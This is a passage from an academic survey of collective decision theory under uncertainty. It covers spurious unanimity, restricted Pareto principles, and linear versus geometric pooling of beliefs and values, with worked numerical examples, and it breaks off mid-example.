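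Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, study a less drastic version. Each person has one utility function but may consider several probability functions plausible. A person *unambiguously* prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected utility under every one of these probability functions. The group's preferences have the same form, and the group must share any unambiguous preference that all its members have.

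In an example from Danan and colleagues, the European Commission is assessing a climate policy that affects France and Britain. The French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10 and 50 percent, while the British government thinks it is between 40 and 60 percent. Danan and colleagues prove that the Commission can give weight to both governments only if it uses probabilities that both consider plausible, here 40 to 50 percent. The theorem assumes that each government has a preference between some two outcomes that the other government ranks equally.

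To see why, suppose a prize matters only to Britain. Britain would rather receive it if there is 4°C of warming than have a 39 percent chance of receiving it. France doesn't care, so if the Commission gives Britain any weight, it must agree with Britain and can't use a probability below 39 percent for that warming. Similarly, a prize that matters only to France prevents the Commission from using a probability above 50 percent.

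The Commission therefore ends up with a narrower range than either government. If the top of France's range fell to 41 percent, the Commission would have to put the chance between 40 and 41 percent, even though the governments would disagree more. If the top of France's range fell to 30 percent, the two ranges would no longer overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. A government with a single probability instead of a range would either impose it on the Commission or have no influence.

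The Commission can't avoid this by using every probability between those of its members. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) shows that aggregation remains impossible under this approach. A wider range leaves the Commission undecided when Britain has a clear preference and France has no objection.

The Commission may also endorse something that neither government would. Suppose a sea wall would cost France 0.3 and Britain 0.45, and would be worth 1 to each country if there were 4°C of warming and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability of 4°C of warming. Neither government unambiguously prefers to build the wall, because each considers some values of p plausible at which the wall isn't worth its share of the cost. But the total expected net benefit is 2p − 0.75, which is positive for every p from 0.4 to 0.5, so the Commission prefers to build it.

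A natural remedy, respecting shared doubts as well as shared preferences, also leads to a severe impossibility result. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves this for the principle that if no member judges one option to be at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either.

People often have to choose even when their beliefs are imprecise, and how they choose can cause further conflict. In *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) describe a country whose fishing and technology industries both expect the sea to warm by between 2 and 4 degrees. At 3 degrees or more, predators would wipe out the fish unless the country had installed an expensive defence. With less warming, the defence would have no benefit and would reduce the catch. Both industries judge each option by its worst case, and both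 want the defence. The technology industry wants it because the defence is its own product, and the fishing industry wants it because without it they could lose all the fish. But if a neighbouring country promised to share its safe waters after serious warming, the fishing industry would no longer want the defence.

The two industries have identical beliefs here, but the fishing industry wants the defence only as a hedge against uncertainty. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud proved in 2008 that a group whose members want different things can't satisfy the ordinary Pareto principle if some of them are cautious about uncertainty in this way. Danan and colleagues avoid this result by applying the principle only to unambiguous preferences, but the members' beliefs must still overlap.

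A sharp boundary between plausible and implausible probabilities is also unrealistic. France might find 50 percent plausible and 51 percent only slightly less so. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, therefore lets plausibility decline gradually. Each probability function p has a number c(p), which is zero for the most plausible functions and larger for less plausible ones. A person considers act f at least as good as act g if, for every p,

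EUₚ(f) + c(p) ≥ EUₚ(g)

where EUₚ is the expected utility calculated with p. The person thus allows f to do worse than g under an implausible probability function, but only by a limited amount. Danan and colleagues' model is the special case in which c(p) is zero for every plausible function and infinite for all the others.

These preferences needn't be transitive. Someone may consider f at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, without considering f at least as good as h. Nakamura accepts this as a reasonable way to represent gradual doubt. But even if intransitive preferences are allowed, a group can give weight to all its members only if there is at least one probability function that they all consider *most* plausible.

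For example, suppose France considers 0.45 the most plausible probability of 4°C of warming, and Britain considers 0.46 the most plausible. For each government, let c(p) be the distance between p and its favoured figure. Now take a bet that matters only to Britain and pays 1 if the warming happens. Britain considers this bet at least as good as a certain payment of 0.46. At a probability of 0.45 the bet is worth 0.01 less than the payment, but Britain allows for a shortfall of exactly 0.01 at that probability. If the Commission considered 0.45 most plausible, it would allow for no shortfall there and couldn't agree with Britain. A similar bet that matters only to France rules out 0.46. No other figure satisfies both governments, so the Commission has to ignore one of them even though they differ by only one percentage point.

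## When should unanimous agreement be discounted?

A group with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can't follow every unanimous preference, but it could follow some and ignore others. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, describes a case where ignoring one seems reasonable. All the citizens of a state want it to leave a larger union. Some want the state open to the world and expect independence to open it, while the others want it isolated and expect independence to isolate it. The table gives possible numbers for two camps of equal size.

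| | Credence that independence brings openness | Utility of openness | Utility of isolation | Utility of staying | Expected utility of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp that wants openness | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 6 | **9** |
| Camp that wants isolation | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | **9** |
| Average | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | **6** | 5 |

Every citizen prefers independence, but the averages favour staying whatever the pooled probability, as in the duel. Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity* because people prefer the same act for conflicting reasons.

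Spurious unanimity doesn't require strong disagreement about the facts. Suppose Nora wants the fair on Saturday and Felix wants it on Sunday. Plan A holds it on Saturday if some event happens and on Sunday otherwise, while plan B does the reverse. Someone whose credence in the event is p prefers plan A if

(2p − 1) · (u(Saturday) − u(Sunday)) > 0

Both factors are positive for Nora if her credence is above one half, and both are negative for Felix if his is below one half. The product is positive in either case, so both prefer plan A. Mongin shows that, under Savage's axioms, whenever two people's probabilities differ at all, there is an event to which one gives a probability above one half and the other a probability below it. For example, if Nora's credence in rain is 0.60 and Felix's is 0.58, the event could be rain together with success in an unrelated draw that both give an 85 percent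 chance. Nora's credence in this event is 0.51 and Felix's is 0.493.

### Why conflicting reasons might matter

Mongin imagines an international organisation that will pay for a bridge between two countries if the people of the poorer one want it. One camp there hopes that foreign goods and businesses will sweep away a backward way of life, and expects the bridge to bring them in. The other camp treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build. His argument rests on three claims about any observer who has to judge what is best for a society:

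- The observer needs a reason to rank the option that everybody prefers above the alternative.
- People's preferences are not in themselves such a reason.
- The observer may draw reasons only from people's preferences and from their reasons for having them.

So the observer has to rely on people's own reasons, but these conflict. Nobody can consistently believe both that the bridge will transform the country and that it will barely change it. To choose between the camps, the observer would need a further principle, which the last claim rules out. The agreement is no reason to refuse the bridge either. The observer may still favour it, but only by siding with one camp.

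The argument rests mostly on the claim that preferences are not reasons. Mongin points out that someone may prefer reading to exercise without having a claim to better-funded libraries. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for him. People who want a bridge may not have thought about how it will redirect trade.

A defender of the Pareto principle can reply that a considered preference is different from a taste or an oversight, and that if everyone affected shares it, that is itself a reason to follow it, because it is their country. Mongin thinks such replies confuse preferring with deciding. If the citizens vote unanimously for independence, they have made a decision, and democratic principles may require others to respect it whatever the voters' reasons. A decision can even differ from what people prefer, as when voters unanimously elect a president for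 tactical reasons though many of them would rather have someone else. But a planner who knows only what people prefer can't appeal to a decision they haven't made.

The defender can also deny that anyone needs to choose between the camps, because each camp's beliefs and values together favour independence. This is a good answer for an agent who only has to carry out the citizens' wishes. It is less convincing for an official who has to explain why independence would be good. In the example, an official who gives the camps equal weight would judge staying better, whatever probability he gave to openness.

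A more radical reply is that we can't distinguish spurious agreement from genuine agreement using preferences alone, because preferences don't reveal people's beliefs if utilities depend on the state. Dietrich notes that people might react to this in two opposite ways. Some might trust the Pareto principle less, since any agreement could be spurious. Others might give up the idea of spurious unanimity and return to the full principle, a view that the economist Yves Sprumont has developed. But preferences are rarely our only evidence, since people such as campaigners for independence usually say both what they want and what they expect.

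Mongin extends his argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make life easier for the poor. Cynics welcome the loss of tradition but dislike the help to the poor, and sentimentalists feel the reverse. Both groups still prefer the bridge to no bridge. Mongin thinks the observer shouldn't simply endorse this agreement either. This claim is much harder to accept, because ordinary compromises also combine things that different people want. Both groups will get what they expect from the bridge, whereas one camp in the secession case will regret its choice. This suggests that agreement should be discounted mainly when it depends on somebody being wrong about the facts, rather than whenever people's reasons differ.

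Economists who apply the Pareto principle to outcomes that are certain, but not to uncertain prospects, take a similar view. Their critics object that hardly any outcome is final. Openness, for example, might bring wealth or unemployment, so people who all prefer it could still hold conflicting beliefs about what it would bring, and their preferences could depend on those beliefs. Mongin finds this objection powerful.

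### A Pareto principle for shared probabilities

An obvious fix is to apply the principle only when people agree about the relevant facts. Gilboa and colleagues call an act a *lottery* if everyone assigns the same probability to each of its possible results. Their restricted Pareto principle requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone in it is. The principle doesn't apply to independence, because the two camps disagree about the chance of openness.

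Their theorem assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and that everyone's probabilities allow events to be divided as finely as we like. The restricted principle then holds exactly when the group's probability for every event E and its utility for every outcome x have the forms

P(E) = v₁p₁(E) + … + vₙpₙ(E)

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + a constant

where the belief weights v₁, …, vₙ sum to one. The formula for utilities resembles Harsanyi's. The formula for probabilities is more surprising, because the principle applies only to acts whose probabilities everyone agrees on, yet it determines how the group must pool credences on which people disagree.

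To see why, suppose every member gives an event a probability of one half. Take two outcomes that the group values differently. One bet gives the better outcome if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't, and a second bet reverses them. Every member is indifferent between the bets, so the group must be too. The group must therefore give the event a probability of one half.

Next, suppose each member gives two events the same probability, but the group does not. For example, Nora gives both A and B 0.6, and Felix gives both 0.3, while the group gives A 0.4 and B 0.5. Then Nora gives "not B" 0.4, Felix gives it 0.7 and the group gives it 0.5. Because events can be divided finely, there is another event to which Nora, Felix and the group each give a probability halfway between those they give A and "not B". Nora and Felix both give this event 0.5, but the group gives it 0.45, which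 the first step excludes. So the group's probability for an event can depend only on the members' probabilities for that event.

The same method of constructing events between two others shows that the group's credence must change in proportion to the members' credences. If Nora's and Felix's credences in one event are each halfway between their credences in two others, the group's credence in that event must also be halfway between its credences in the other two. The pooling rule is therefore linear.

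So when the members agree on a probability, the group adopts it. The members and the group therefore assign the same probabilities to every lottery, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, and we can build lotteries with any odds from finely divisible events. The theorem then gives the formula for utilities.

The result doesn't exclude dictators. If a group copies Ruth's probabilities and utilities, it will be indifferent whenever everyone is, because Ruth will be. It could also take its probabilities from Ruth and its utilities from Felix. The theorem also permits negative weights. Gilboa and colleagues note that stronger conditions, similar to those of Harsanyi and Mongin, would make all the weights positive.

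Gilboa and colleagues also see a political benefit in the theorem. If combining everyone's preferences were impossible, a government with a narrow majority might feel free to ignore everyone else. Their result shows that a group can give weight to all its members if it stops treating spurious agreement as binding.

The restricted principle does not directly cover some sound agreements. For example, if Nora and Felix share Ruth's utilities, they have good reason to agree on the hall, because their credences in rain differ but are both high enough to make it the better choice. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* discusses a principle from Billot and Qu that covers such cases. Under this principle, the group must follow a shared preference if every member would still have it after adopting any other member's beliefs. Nora and Felix would still prefer the hall if they swapped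 credences. The secessionists' agreement would not survive such a swap, because someone who wants isolation but adopts the other camp's beliefs expects only 1 from independence, compared with 6 from staying.

### When shared probabilities mislead

Agreement on the relevant probability can itself be a mistake. Suppose the lights in the hall fail before the fair, and the cause must be a blown fuse, faulty wiring or a failure in the street's power supply. Nora has inspected the wiring and found it sound, and Felix has tested the fuse and found that it works. The table shows their credences after these checks and the results of pooling them with equal weights.

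| | Fuse | Wiring | Power supply | Fault is in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Felix | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Linear pool | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | **0.9** |
| Geometric or multiplicative pool | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

Nora and Felix both want the lights back on, and both would call an electrician rather than the power company. They agree about the value of each outcome and about the only probability that matters to the choice, which is a 0.9 probability that the fault is in the hall. But Nora knows that the wiring is sound and Felix knows that the fuse works, so the fault must be in the power supply. A linear pool still gives a fault in the hall a probability of 0.9, whatever the weights, so following it would mean calling the electrician.

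Neither person has reasoned badly. They could both have started with probabilities of 9/19 for the fuse, 9/19 for the wiring and 1/19 for the power supply, then updated correctly on what they found. Mongin and Pivato call this problem *complementary ignorance* in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (2019).

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, give a similar example in which the planner also has private evidence and arrives at the same probability as everyone else. Requiring the planner to share the members' belief before acting on it would therefore not help. They add that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle also knows enough to avoid the mistake, because the zeros in the table show what each person has ruled out.

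Mongin found a related problem in 1997, seven years before the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues. Suppose 10 percent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Nora and Felix each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each then reports the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. The total is even only when both balls are the same color, so someone who drew white says 0.1 and someone who drew black says 0.9. If both say 0.1, both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

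If Nora and Felix heard each other's reports, they would work this out. But talking in the hall may not be enough if each says only "I'm 90 percent sure the fault is in here", because Felix may assume that Nora has also tested the fuse. The committee would have to ask them why they think so.

### Narrower conditions

Three later proposals limit the Pareto principle further. The table compares them with the condition of Gilboa and colleagues.

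| Proposal | When must the group follow unanimous agreement? | What does this imply for the group's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Gilboa and colleagues | When people agree on the probabilities relevant to the choice | They are a linear pool |
| Dietrich | When people agree on the probability of every event | They match any probabilities that all the members share |
| Mongin and Pivato | When the choice depends only on a source of chance whose odds everyone accepts | They match the accepted odds, but are otherwise free |
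| Pivato and Tchouante | When the choice is between gambles on which people with different beliefs come to agree | Nothing |

Dietrich's proposal responds to what he calls *indirectly spurious* agreement, in which people share a belief for conflicting reasons. He imagines a group who all want Britain to stay in the European Union because they think leaving would harm the economy. Some think so because they believe government advisers predicted harm and are right, others because they believe the advisers denied it and are wrong. If people must agree about every event, they must also agree about what the advisers said and whether to trust them.

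The condition doesn't apply to the broken lights, since Nora and Felix disagree about the fuse. The group can therefore use geometric pooling, which Dietrich derives by adding requirements about updating and continuity.

Dietrich's condition is safe only if the listed events include everything on which people base their beliefs. He holds that it avoids every kind of spurious agreement, but if the committee lists only "fault in the hall" and "fault in the power supply", Nora and Felix agree about everything on the list, and the condition requires the committee to call the electrician. The condition also prevents a panel from going above 0.9 when its experts all say 0.9 on separate evidence.

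Mongin and Pivato instead separate two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the committee will draw lots for the stalls under cover. People may disagree about the chance of rain but accept the same odds in the draw, and learning about the weather doesn't affect how they rank different draws. Under one of Mongin and Pivato's solutions, the group must follow unanimous preferences between draws once the weather is fixed. The group then values outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities and uses the shared odds for the draw, but its probability of rain need not be related to anybody's credence. The group need not follow Nora and Felix's agreement about the lights, because that agreement concerns the kind of fact on which people may disagree.

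Mongin and Pivato's other solution keeps the full ex ante Pareto principle, and the group forms no probability of rain. They accept that this solution still gives weight to spurious unanimity, but they count it as an advantage that the group can value outcomes differently in different weather.

Pivato and Tchouante don't need a separate source of chance such as a draw. They use an idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who explained why people can agree on the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it will spin. Suppose Nora and Felix are both sure that between 0 and 1 centimetre of rain will fall. Nora thinks all amounts are equally likely, while Felix thinks an amount's likelihood is proportional to its size. Nora's credence that more than half a centimetre will fall is 0.5, and Felix's is 0.75. But they nearly agree on how likely it is that a later decimal digit of the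 amount will be odd.

| Event | Nora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| First decimal digit is odd | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Second decimal digit is odd | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| Third decimal digit is odd | 0.5 | 0.5005 |

A gamble on a distant digit is therefore almost the same as one on a fair coin. Pivato and Tchouante require that if everyone prefers one series of such gambles to another as the digits become more distant, the group does not have the opposite preference. If there are at least two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities with no negative weights. Some weights may be zero, so the condition still permits a dictator over values.

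Private evidence can't create misleading agreement about these gambles. If Felix learns that more than half a centimetre will fall, he changes his forecast but not his odds on a distant digit. The condition also doesn't constrain what the group should believe. Pivato and Tchouante regard this as a strength because they see no reason why one theorem should settle both how to weigh people's interests, which is an ethical question, and how likely it is to rain, which isn't.

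The drawback is that the condition doesn't determine whom the committee should call about the lights. Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate principle for beliefs, which applies to choices with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. For members with ordinary probabilities, it leads back to a weighted average. In the hall, the two outcomes are light and darkness, so under this principle the committee would again call the electrician. A group whose members have private evidence would do better to drop the principle and use a pooling rule that combines what they know.

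### Agreeing to withhold judgement

Even people with identical beliefs can reach spurious agreement if those beliefs are imprecise. Kurata and Nakamura give an example in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, published in December 2025. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform whose results depend on whether state A or state B holds. Both consider every probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. The reform would give Ann a utility of 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and would give Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. If p is the probability of state A, the reform is worth

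- 100p − 70 to Ann, which is positive if p is above 0.7
- 30 − 100p to Bob, which is positive if p is below 0.3

Neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, because for each of them the reform is better at some plausible probability. If the group has to respect this shared doubt, it can't judge the status quo to be at least as good either. But the reform is worth −40 to the two together at every p, so a group that weights them equally must prefer the status quo.

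Ann and Bob have the same range of probabilities, but Ann's doubt depends on probabilities such as 0.8 and Bob's on probabilities such as 0.2. They can therefore disagree about the facts without holding different beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's values are diverse enough, a group that respects shared doubts can give weight to several people's values only if those people all have the same single probability function.

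A defender of the ordinary Pareto principle can avoid this result by refusing to count shared doubt as agreement. The ordinary principle doesn't apply to Ann and Bob, since neither prefers the reform, or the status quo, at every plausible probability. But silence can be informative, as when voters abstain because they trust neither option, and Kurata and Nakamura don't think a group should ignore it.

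They propose respecting shared doubts only when people rank the relevant outcomes the same way. Suppose the reform now gives both Ann and Bob 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.7. Ann thinks p could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob thinks it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3, so neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. An earlier principle from Danan and colleagues would still let the group adopt 0.8 as its only value for p and choose the reform.

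Kurata and Nakamura's version forbids this. For any probability in Ann's range and any in Bob's, the group must treat some weighted average of the two as plausible. With 0.6 and 0.3, the group must include a probability between them, and the reform is worse than the status quo at any such probability.

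## What rules combine beliefs and values in two stages?

A group that pools beliefs and values separately has to choose a rule for each. Under the *linear-linear* rule, which follows from the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues, the group takes weighted averages of its members' probabilities and of their utilities. Dietrich proposes a *linear-geometric* rule, which averages utilities the same way but pools probabilities geometrically. The two rules often lead to the same choice until the group learns something new.

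### A duel with news

Dietrich adds a third state to the duel. The first man is stronger in state 1, the second man is stronger in state 2, and the second man has a better weapon in state 3, so the first man wins only in state 1. Both men value winning at 1 and calling off the duel at 0. The first man values dying at −5, but the second man is reckless and values it at 0.

| Before the news | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility of the duel |
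|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Linear-linear group | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | **−0.75** |
| Linear-geometric group | 0.504 | 0.122 | 0.374 | **−0.74** |

With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second man does. The duel is therefore worthwhile for the group only if its credence that the first man will win is above 0.8. Both rules put that credence at about 0.5, so the group refuses.

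Both men then learn that the second man has no better weapon, which rules out state 3.

| After the news | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear-linear group, pooling the new credences | 0.72 | 0.28 | **−0.19** |
| Linear-linear group, updating its earlier pool | 0.83 | 0.17 | **+0.08** |
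| Linear-geometric group, by either method | 0.80 | 0.20 | **+0.01** |

The linear-linear group refuses the duel if it pools again but accepts it if it updates its earlier probabilities. The linear-geometric group accepts it either way, though only narrowly, since its credence is 0.805. The linear-geometric group's consistency in this example doesn't show that accepting is the right answer.

Raiffa's formula for adjusting the weights would make the linear-linear group consistent. The first man gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so their weights would become 0.75 and 0.25, and the group's credence in state 1 would be 0.83. But the group can't work out these weights from the men's current opinions. If the second man had started with credences of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, his current opinions would be the same, but the formula would leave the weights equal. Dietrich notes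 that weights based only on members' current preferences can't solve the problem, unless one person's beliefs get all the weight.

### What inconsistency costs

Suppose somebody offers to arrange a duel that will go ahead only if there is no better weapon. Before learning whether a better weapon exists, the linear-linear group gives that condition a probability of 0.6 and expects +0.08 from the duel if it holds. The arrangement is therefore worth about 0.05 to the group, which pays 0.04 for it, measured in its own utility. If there is a better weapon, the group has lost the fee. If there isn't, the group pools again, now expects −0.19 from the duel, and pays 0.15 to cancel. The group loses either way, so the two deals form a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that guarantees a loss. Dietrich points out that a group's own members could exploit it in this way.

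Such a group also can't rely on itself to follow its own plans. A town might plan to build a flood wall if a survey shows that the river is rising, save for years to pay for it, and then decide against the wall after the survey shows a rise.

The group could avoid these losses by pooling once and then updating the result. But two groups whose members now have identical opinions could choose differently because they first pooled at different times.

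### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and that there is always at least one state that nobody has ruled out. He adds three conditions:

- **Dynamic rationality:** when everybody learns that some event has happened, the group's new preferences are its old ones conditional on that event.
- **Minimal Pareto:** if all the members have the same probability for every event and are all indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
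- **Continuity:** small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

If the members' values stay fixed and there are at least three states, only linear-geometric rules meet all these conditions.

The argument for averaging utilities starts with the case where all members have the same beliefs and Harsanyi's theorem applies. Updating changes people's beliefs but not their values, and Dietrich shows that a series of updates can connect any two sets of beliefs the members might have. The group's utilities must therefore stay the same when only the members' beliefs change.

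For probabilities, suppose everybody learns that either state 1 or state 2 is the true one. Nobody's odds between these states change, so the group's odds can't change either. It follows that the group's odds between two states depend only on the members' odds between them. Dietrich shows that a single function f gives the group's odds for every pair of states. With a third state, the odds of 1 to 2 multiplied by the odds of 2 to 3 must equal the odds of 1 to 3. If x and y list the members' odds for the first two pairs, then

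f(xy) = f(x) · f(y)

The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation raise each member's odds to some power and multiply the results. The powers must sum to one, because the group adopts any probabilities that all its members share.

The equation can't be derived with only two states, because the derivation needs a third. News that rules out one of two states also leaves everybody certain of the other, so a linear pool passes the test too. This exception holds only if news rules states out. If Nora and Felix, with credences in rain of 0.9 and 0.6, hear a forecast that doubles the odds on rain, averaging before they update gives 0.857 and averaging afterwards gives 0.849. A committee that averages credences and learns from forecasts would therefore be inconsistent even if rain and dry weather were the only states.

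The linear-geometric rule can violate the restricted Pareto principle of Gilboa and colleagues, as it does when Nora and Felix agree that the fault with the lights is in the hall. Dietrich conjectures that any continuous rule satisfying both this principle and dynamic rationality must take all its beliefs from one person.

The result of geometric pooling also depends on how finely the group divides the states. Dietrich replies that linear pooling is not stable in practice either, because people often revise their old credences when they become aware of new possibilities. This is only a partial defence, because those revisions are what change the linear pool, while a geometric pool can change even when nobody revises their credences.

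### Brandl's rule for setting the weights

Gilboa and colleagues let the weights vary from one decision to the next. Brandl (2021) points out in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* that their theorem may then not exclude anything, because when there are at least as many people as outcomes, almost any utility function is some weighted combination of the members' utilities.

Brandl's own rule leaves no weights to choose. The group takes the plain average of its members' probabilities. It rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, then adds them up. Anybody who is indifferent between all acts is left out of both calculations. Six conditions lead to this rule:

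- **Restricted monotonicity:** suppose the group is indifferent between two acts while Ruth is indifferent between all acts. If she then forms preferences, and gives the possible results of both acts the same probabilities as the group did, the group must now rank the two acts as she does.
- **Independence of redundant acts:** an act is redundant if some other act is just as good in everyone's eyes. The group's ranking of the remaining acts can't depend on how people rank the redundant ones.
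- **Faithfulness:** if everybody is indifferent between all acts, so is the group.
- **No belief imposition:** nobody can make the group adopt their beliefs, unless the others would have reached those beliefs without them.
- **Continuity:** this is the same requirement as in Dietrich's theorem.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the names of the members makes no difference.

Much of the result depends on restricted monotonicity, which prevents a person's weights from depending on what other people think or want. Brandl's independence of redundant acts then makes the weights constant. This second condition is weaker than Arrow's condition about pairs of options. Suppose two people have opposite favourites, each worth 1 to one person and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth the same to both. Arrow's condition would require the group to rank the three options the same way whether the compromise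 was worth 0.05 or 0.95 to each person. Independence of redundant acts allows the ranking to differ between the two cases.

The theorem requires at least three people and four outcomes, and excludes cases where everyone's utilities are identical or exactly opposed. But we can still apply the formula to Dietrich's duel to see how much the scaling matters. The first man's utilities range from −5 to 1 and the second man's from 0 to 1, so if we weight those numbers equally, the first man's range counts six times as much. After rescaling, calling off the duel is worth 0.83 to the first man and 0 to the second, while a duel is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The total is 1 for a duel and 0.83 for no duel, so the group chooses the duel whoever it believes would win.

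Brandl accepts that the scaling makes sense only if the list includes each person's best and worst feasible outcomes. Suppose the second man values public disgrace at −9 and the first man thinks it no worse than death. Once disgrace is on the list, the second man's scaled utility is 1 for winning and 0.9 for either dying or calling off the duel. The group's total is now 1.9 if the first man wins, 1 if the second man wins and 1.73 if nobody fights. If the men's chances are even, a duel is worth 1.45, so the group refuses. Adding an outcome that nobody has proposed changed the decision, so whoever writes the list has considerable power.

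A group can scale utilities this way without pooling beliefs. Brandl describes a rule from Sprumont that uses the same scaling but calculates each person's expected utility with that person's own probabilities.

### Billot and Qu: swapping beliefs and talking

The linear-linear rule also follows from the principle that binds the group to shared preferences only if they would survive a swap of beliefs. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, prove that this principle is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately. The principle binds the committee to call the electrician about the lights, because Nora and Felix each give a fault in the hall a probability of 0.9 and would still want to call after swapping beliefs. It doesn't bind the group to the duellists' agreement, which would not survive a swap.

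*Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (Billot and Qu, 2022) describes how discussion could produce the averages. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with an average of everyone's, weighted by how much they trust each person. Suppose Nora trusts herself and Felix equally, while Felix gives his own opinion three quarters of the weight. After one round, Nora's credence in rain falls from 0.9 to 0.75 and Felix's rises from 0.6 to 0.675. If they continue, both approach 0.7, which is a linear pool with weights of one third for Nora and two thirds for Felix. Felix gets more weight because he trusts himself more than Nora trusts herself, whether or not he knows more about the weather.

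If people instead combine opinions geometrically in each round, they approach a geometric pool. Billot and Qu choose between the results with another Pareto condition: the group must share any preference that everyone would have if they combined their own beliefs with the group's utilities, or their own utilities with the group's beliefs. Only averages satisfy this condition. Billot and Qu's model uses the same trust weights for beliefs and tastes, which is hard to justify because Felix's skill at forecasting gives Nora no reason to adopt his taste in fairs.

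### Should the weights for beliefs and values differ?

Suppose Nora has a much better forecasting record than Felix, but they care equally about next year's fair. Nora's credence in rain is 0.3 and Felix's is 0.7. Both value a good fair at 1 and a washed-out one at 0, but Nora values a cramped fair in the hall at 0.4 and Felix values it at 0.9.

| Weights for Nora and Felix | Pooled credence in rain | Value of the field | Value of the hall |
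|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for beliefs and values | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.65** |
| 0.8 and 0.2 for beliefs, equal for values | 0.38 | 0.62 | **0.65** |
| 0.8 and 0.2 for beliefs and values | 0.38 | **0.62** | 0.50 |

If Nora's forecasting record also gives her more weight on values, the committee chooses the field because her dislike of crowds counts four times as much as Felix's tolerance of them. Using separate weights for beliefs and values avoids this and fits Pivato and Tchouante's view that pooling beliefs is a problem about knowledge and pooling values is a problem about ethics.

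The theorems of Gilboa and colleagues and of Dietrich allow one set of weights for beliefs and another for utilities, with no required connection between them, as does Brandl's theorem without anonymity. Anonymity gives all members equal weight in both sets, because swapping two members' names swaps their beliefs and values together. This requirement is natural for values but less natural for beliefs, since it makes the committee treat an expert and a novice alike. A committee could drop anonymity and still choose equal weights for values.

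Under Dietrich's theorem, the weights can change with the members' values but not with their probabilities. The committee could give Felix less weight because of his past record, but not because his current credence looks extreme.

One objection is that separate weights make lying about beliefs more tempting. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) warns that people may exaggerate their beliefs when a group pools them before making a decision. In the second row of the table, the committee would choose the field if its pooled credence in rain were below 0.35. Nora can lower it to 0.34 by reporting 0.25 instead of 0.3. If beliefs were weighted equally, even a report of zero would produce only a tie.

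The committee also has to decide who is competent. Members who expect to lose an argument about values could try to win it by disputing their opponents' expertise. A fixed weight also gives each member the same influence on every question, though Nora may know more about rain and Felix more about boilers. These objections are strongest when nobody has a clear record. The committee could then keep a range of weighted averages instead of choosing one. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) develops this approach. Where forecasts have been scored for years, equal weights would ignore useful evidence.

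### When choices don't reveal beliefs

Separate weights are useful only if the group can tell its members' beliefs from their values. Suppose Felix is a farmer who thinks a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. Drought would ruin his crops, so £100 would be worth four times as much to him in a dry summer. When he compares small bets, all that matters is his credence in each state multiplied by the value of money in that state:

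- **Wet:** 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- **Dry:** 0.5 × 4 = 2

Another person might have a credence of 0.2 in a wet summer and value £100 at 2.5 in either state. Their products of credence and value would be the same as Felix's (0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2), so they would make exactly the same choices between bets. An observer therefore can't tell from Felix's bets whether he thinks a drought is likely or would value money more in one.

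Mongin gives the general rule in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, a version of an article he published in 1998. We can replace a person's probabilities p with any others, q, that give zero to the same states, if we also multiply the utilities in each remaining state s by p(s)/q(s). Probability times utility then stays the same in every state, so the person's preferences do too.

The difference matters for separate pooling. Suppose Nora's credence in a wet summer is 0.9, and £100 is worth 1 to her whatever the weather. She and Felix must choose between two insurance policies. One pays each of them £100 if the summer is wet, and the other pays each of them £100 if it is dry. They pool linearly with equal weights.

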